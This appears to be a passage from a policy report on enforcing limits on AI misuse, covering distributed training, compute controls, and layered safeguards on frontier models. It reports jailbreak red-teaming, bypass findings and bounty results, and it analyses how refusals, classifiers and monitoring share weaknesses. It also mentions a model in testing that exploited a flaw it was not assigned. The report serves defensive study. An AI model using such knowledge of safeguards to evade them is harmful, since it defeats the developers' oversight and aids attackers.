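Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models, but that the computation used in such training was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models. At those rates, training over the internet would catch up in five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far,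 could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Models trained over the internet therefore look much more likely to pass the EU threshold than to match those of the leading developers.

The participants' hardware affects what a provider can see of such a run. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Anyone who rented them would have looked to the rental company like an ordinary small customer training a model. The participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts. However, the stored files contained only compressed numbers. If a home computer took part in the Pluralis run, the internet company could see regular traffic and the electricity company could see a higher bill.

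These projects operated openly and published their methods and results. Their supporters see them as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. The projects matter for enforcement because a group that wanted to hide could use similar methods.

### Inference shared among volunteers

Volunteers can also pool their computers to run a trained model that is too big for any one machine. With BigScience's *Petals*, each participant loads some of the model's layers and passes the results to the next machine. Petals supports models of up to 405 billion weights. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that can run a model on one machine, send the request to another, or split the model among several. The software is aimed mostly at teams that want to use hardware they already own.

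In a network like Petals, a volunteer's machine processes the intermediate numbers for the model layers it hosts. It doesn't receive the conversation as readable text, although a determined volunteer might reconstruct some of it. The internet company sees data moving between computers. Nobody in the network has as complete a view of a conversation as OpenAI has in ChatGPT, and no single company can end the service by closing an account.

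Shared inference has little appeal for the phishing fraudster. Petals runs Llama 2 70B at up to six tokens a second, so the 300 emails would take more than four hours, and strangers' computers would process them. A smaller model on the fraudster's own graphics card is faster and more private. Shared inference would matter more to someone who needs a very large model but can't afford the chips and can't rent them safely.

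### Controls that remain

Governments can still control who buys the most powerful chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas distributed training could split the training of a large model among several smaller sites. The paper suggests that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly argues that regulations must be designed to detect secret distributed training.

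Export controls are weaker after a chip is sold. Ansari points out that they give governments no way to confirm who is using a chip or whether someone has diverted it through another country. Millions of powerful chips are also already in use. No plausible chip control would stop a fraudster from running a small model on a gaming card, since governments would have to restrict a product that people buy to play games.

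A developer has more influence over a model before releasing it. SentinelLABS found that three families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, were consistently the most common on exposed servers, so decisions by Meta, Alibaba and Google affected thousands of machines those companies will never see. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told reporters that the original developer shares responsibility for a model after its release.

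A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data. Refusals only hide knowledge that the model still has, but if the model never learned how to make a virus more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal how. The user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it or include it in the prompt. This is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for an expert who already has the papers. Stability AI had a similarly partial effect when it removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

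The method suits narrow subjects such as virus engineering better than fraud or hacking. A developer can't remove everything useful for phishing without also removing ordinary business letters, and removing all material on software flaws would leave a model unable to help fix them.

Other controls apply when someone tries to use the model's output to cause harm. A person who has designed a dangerous virus on a private computer may still need to order DNA, and a synthesis company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. A phishing fraudster needs a way to send the emails, a host for the fake bank page and an account to receive the money. The companies that provide these services can each refuse the fraudster without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the text.

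These checks work equally well against open and closed models, but only if the misuse depends on an outside company. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague on his home computer and shows it to friends on his phone needs no host or payment service. DNA screening also protects little if a buyer can find a company that doesn't screen orders.

### Whether strict services push misusers to open models

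Some critics argue that strict rules on ChatGPT or Claude only push people who want to misuse AI to open models, where nobody can watch them. This happens in some cases. People who make sexual deepfakes have built large communities around open image models, and the virus researchers Anthropic banned soon had access to other companies' more permissive models.

But many misusers go to a lot of trouble to keep using the leading services. Criminals steal API keys or buy stolen ones, even though they could download an open model for free. Lenhard describes a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, though some of its buyers may simply live in countries that the developers exclude. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught chose Claude when it could presumably have afforded its own hardware.

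This evidence is lopsided because AI companies can report only the misuse they find on their own services. Criminals sometimes reveal other misuse by accident. In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to INC and The Gentlemen, two ransomware groups whose members lock victims' files and demand payment. The servers held stolen credentials and 8,257 AI messages, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026). Leaks like this don't depend on an AI company's detection methods, but they over-represent careless criminals.

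The attackers who hijacked private servers may have done so more for the free, anonymous computing than for the lack of rules. If so, looser rules on commercial services would not bring them back.

Blocked users are most likely to switch to open models when a small one is good enough, as it is for phishing emails. Blocking a fraudster on ChatGPT may then do little more than delay them, and OpenAI can no longer see what they do. Allowing the requests would let OpenAI keep watching, but ChatGPT would be writing the phishing emails. The best closed models' lead over open models is more valuable for finding and exploiting software flaws. Even if open models catch up within months, restricting the stronger closed models to vetted defenders gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools.

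## How enforcement combines with evaluations and model safeguards

Developers test what a model can do before they release it, and use the results to decide how closely to guard it. If the tests reveal dangerous capabilities, developers strengthen the model's refusals, which they train into the weights, and its classifiers, which can block a request or an answer. Account monitoring then checks for misuse across many exchanges. Developers use the cases it finds to improve the classifiers and design the next tests.

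### From a test result to a required protection

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and the protection each one requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

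In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its coming model GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening the safeguards. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September.

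OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have benefited from seeing old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

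In a longer test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. The Critical definition is about hardened systems, so a less cautious company might have cited these results to argue for a lower rating.

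The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since added stronger evidence. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

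| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

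AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. That is the right way to measure how much protection a model needs, because a refusal in testing could hide an ability that an attacker might later gain access to. But the results don't show how easily an ordinary OpenAI customer could get the same help.

The rating also determined how OpenAI handled Astra before release. It encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and monitored the model's work inside the company. Anyone who stole the weights would escape the classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI rated two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, one level lower and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6.

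### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can offer the same abilities with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5 was that wider release. Vetted defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

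Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its answers. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though the testers weren't trying to evade the classifiers.

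The biology safeguards were much less selective. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough. At launch, it therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many from people doing ordinary research. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove these safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

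Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger for Fable than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should still get an answer that is of little use in an attack. Anthropic classed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June as one of these minor cases. It distinguishes them from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range.

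### What refusals and classifiers stop

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with its other safeguards switched off, using prompts that AI attackers had written to get past earlier models.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The table exaggerates the improvement because the prompts targeted the older models' weaknesses. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's methods.

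Even a 91.5% refusal rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance. If each of ten such prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this. A developer therefore also needs classifiers that can block an answer when the model doesn't refuse.

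On Astra, some of OpenAI's classifiers are probes, which read the model's internal activity as it writes. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and OpenAI then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A second system covers all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model that can reason about the rules examines them and blocks high-risk answers. A request for a phishing email about a locked bank account might not match any of these subjects, so the fraudster may face only the model's refusals and ordinary account monitoring.

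SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio's refusal rate is well below OpenAI's own, probably in part because the two organisations differed on which requests the model should refuse. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that the answers the safeguards didn't block varied in how risky they were.

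Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, relaxes the classifiers' limits but keeps the monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involve writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The classifiers' standard limits therefore prevented most of these tasks. The model's own refusals evidently stopped very few, presumably because OpenAI trained it to help with legitimate security work. An attacker who could disguise a request as a defender's and also get past the classifiers would face few refusals from the model. For more advanced and often offensive requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI considers consistent with its aim of keeping safeguards against work outside the programme's scope.

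### How cases found in use improve the safeguards

Account monitoring can change how Astra responds to a particular customer. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI can switch it to a stricter set of refusals that the model learned in training. The model then refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would normally answer. A programmer OpenAI wrongly flagged would find this annoying, but much less so than a ban. OpenAI can also watch the account more closely, suggest that its owner apply for vetted access, or withdraw only the most dangerous abilities.

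Misuse by one customer can also lead to changes for everyone. Guru and colleagues report that their study of 832 banned accounts led Anthropic to start developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. Anthropic now blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft in real time on its most capable models.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system on conversations its investigators have found. It also retries old jailbreaks on each new model. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks enabled Astra to produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Repeating old attacks is an easy way to catch a safeguard that has stopped working, but it can't reveal unreported methods, so OpenAI also runs automated searches for new ones.

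Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in its latest report involved Fable or Mythos. The criminals and spies it described used weaker Claude models. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two months of the period the report covered.

### Why shared weaknesses matter more than the number of layers

Suppose attackers make 1,000 harmful attempts. Refusals stop 90% of them, classifiers stop 90% of the rest, and account monitoring stops 80% of what remains before it does any harm. Two attempts succeed:

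1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2

The second and third percentages apply only to attempts that got past the earlier safeguards, and those attempts are likely to be unusually well disguised. If the disguises that work against the model also work against the classifiers, the classifiers might stop only half of these attempts.

| Attempts remaining | Classifiers stop 90% of the rest | Classifiers stop 50% of the rest |
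|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After refusals | 100 | 100 |
| After classifiers | 10 | 50 |
| After monitoring | 2 | 10 |

The weaker classifier in this example could still score 90% when tested by itself on all 1,000 attempts. It would miss 100 attempts, and the model would have refused 50 of those anyway and helped with the other 50. A developer can find this problem only by testing the classifier on the attempts that the model didn't refuse. For the same reason, multiplying Astra's published refusal rate by a classifier's score on a different set of prompts doesn't give the overall risk.

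Adding another layer may not help much. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first might stop only 10% of what the first one misses, reducing the number of successful attempts from ten to nine. Correcting the shared weakness would reduce it to two without any extra layer.

In the extreme case, an attacker finds a universal jailbreak that defeats both the refusals and the classifiers, and can use it repeatedly. Of 1,000 such attempts, account monitoring would stop 800 and the other 200 would succeed.

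Safeguards share weaknesses when developers train them on the same examples, give them the same definition of harm or have them read the same text. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two make different mistakes. Probes may help too, and account monitoring can use evidence that a jailbreak doesn't affect, such as a stolen card or a login from an unusual country. OpenAI hasn't published how often Astra's safeguards fail together.

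### Arguments that the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind. Anthropic aims to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop attackers before they use the jailbreaks widely. The argument for these safeguards therefore depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the developer responds.

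Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking Fable's cyber safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. A simple statistical rule shows what this result can support. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate and have found none in a given time, the rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than:

3 ÷ hours of testing

After 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. If attackers around the world spent 10,000 hours a year looking, they might find up to 30. They would then have at most 30 days of access a year if the developer closed each jailbreak a day after its discovery, and up to 210 if it took a week. Responding seven times faster can thus reduce the risk as much as making jailbreaks seven times harder to find.

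The calculation assumes that an hour of a tester's work is as productive as an hour of an attacker's. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in a brief first round of testing, so skilled people probably need far less time than the average bounty hunter. An attacker may also keep a discovery secret and use it sparingly, in which case the developer can't respond until its monitoring detects the misuse.

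One portion of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, counting only the work done by the model under attack. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which made it easier for them than for an outsider to find a jailbreak. The testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI introduced measures against them.

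Four outside companies also attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then considered how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability, because a jailbreak is less dangerous if it leaves the model unable to write a working exploit.

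OpenAI put this evidence in an internal report. After an internal safety group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary leaves out details that might help attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check how OpenAI weighed the jailbreaks it found against the results that favoured release.

Governments have checked parts of such arguments. According to Anthropic, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. AISI has tested both Fable's safeguards and Astra's abilities, and it keeps the two questions separate. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) limits its conclusions to the models without cyber safeguards. Its December results make strong safeguards more important, but they do not show that OpenAI has them.

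### How serious a jailbreak is

After the June dispute over Fable, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find it

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. It promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

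A shared scale could prevent some arguments like the one in June. But the developer whose model is at fault has an interest in a low score, so scores in serious cases would be more convincing if someone outside the company assigned them.

### Who is responsible for each layer

A developer that runs its own model controls every layer. Once another company runs or changes the model, the responsibility divides.

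| Layer | Developer's own service | Cloud marketplace | Version fine-tuned by a customer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developer | Developer | Developer tests the original; the new version needs another test | Developer, before release |
| Refusals | Developer | Developer | Developer, but fine-tuning can weaken them | Developer, until a user removes them |
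| Blocking classifiers | Developer | Cloud, developer or both | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if they choose to |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Cloud, developer or both | Whoever runs the model | Nobody on a private machine |

A model sold through a cloud marketplace keeps its refusals because they are in its weights, but the monitoring depends on which service the customer chose. Amazon, for example, sells Claude in two ways. When customers use Bedrock, the stored prompts stay with AWS. When they use a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic says it handles the stored prompts, as it does for its direct customers.

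This division can keep a model's developer from learning about misuse and improving its safeguards. Suppose an attacker using Fable on Bedrock discovers a new way to disguise requests for exploits. AWS's staff may notice the pattern and close the account. Only Anthropic's engineers can retrain the model to refuse these requests, but they don't receive the conversations. The method may keep working on Anthropic's own service and on Google Cloud unless AWS describes it to them. The attacker can also move to another provider, which may not know about the ban.

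There is partly a good reason for the gap, since many customers chose Bedrock to keep their data away from the developer. AWS could close much of it by rewriting an attack as a new example and sending that to Anthropic, without sharing any customer's text. A common severity scale would help the two companies agree on which cases are urgent. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable in June, so a cloud company can contribute to testing as well as monitoring. But a contract specifying what each company must report, and how quickly, would be more dependable than goodwill between firms that also compete.

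Repairs can also reach different platforms at different times. When Anthropic brought Fable back with its new classifier, it gave a date for its own services but said only that it would restore access on the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". Fable was still offline on those clouds, so attackers gained nothing from the delay. If a developer had to repair a model still in use, attackers could exploit the flaw until the last cloud had the fix.

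Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intended it to. When a bank trains a model on its own letters, for example, it changes the weights, and the original test results may no longer apply. If the model still runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, that company can keep checking the text that goes in and out. Probes may need more work, because OpenAI has to train them separately for each model. The company that offers the fine-tuning is best placed to repeat the safety tests, since it has both the changed model and the original results. The bank knows more about what the model is for and who should be allowed to use it.

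The developer of an open-weight model has to make its safety argument before release, without relying on classifiers, account monitoring or a quick response. It should also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. The relevant test is therefore one with the safeguards off, like the one AISI ran on Astra.

AISI also found that open models' hacking abilities were four to seven months behind those of closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sharp improvements that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that published the weights of such a model could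 not add the missing layers of protection afterwards.
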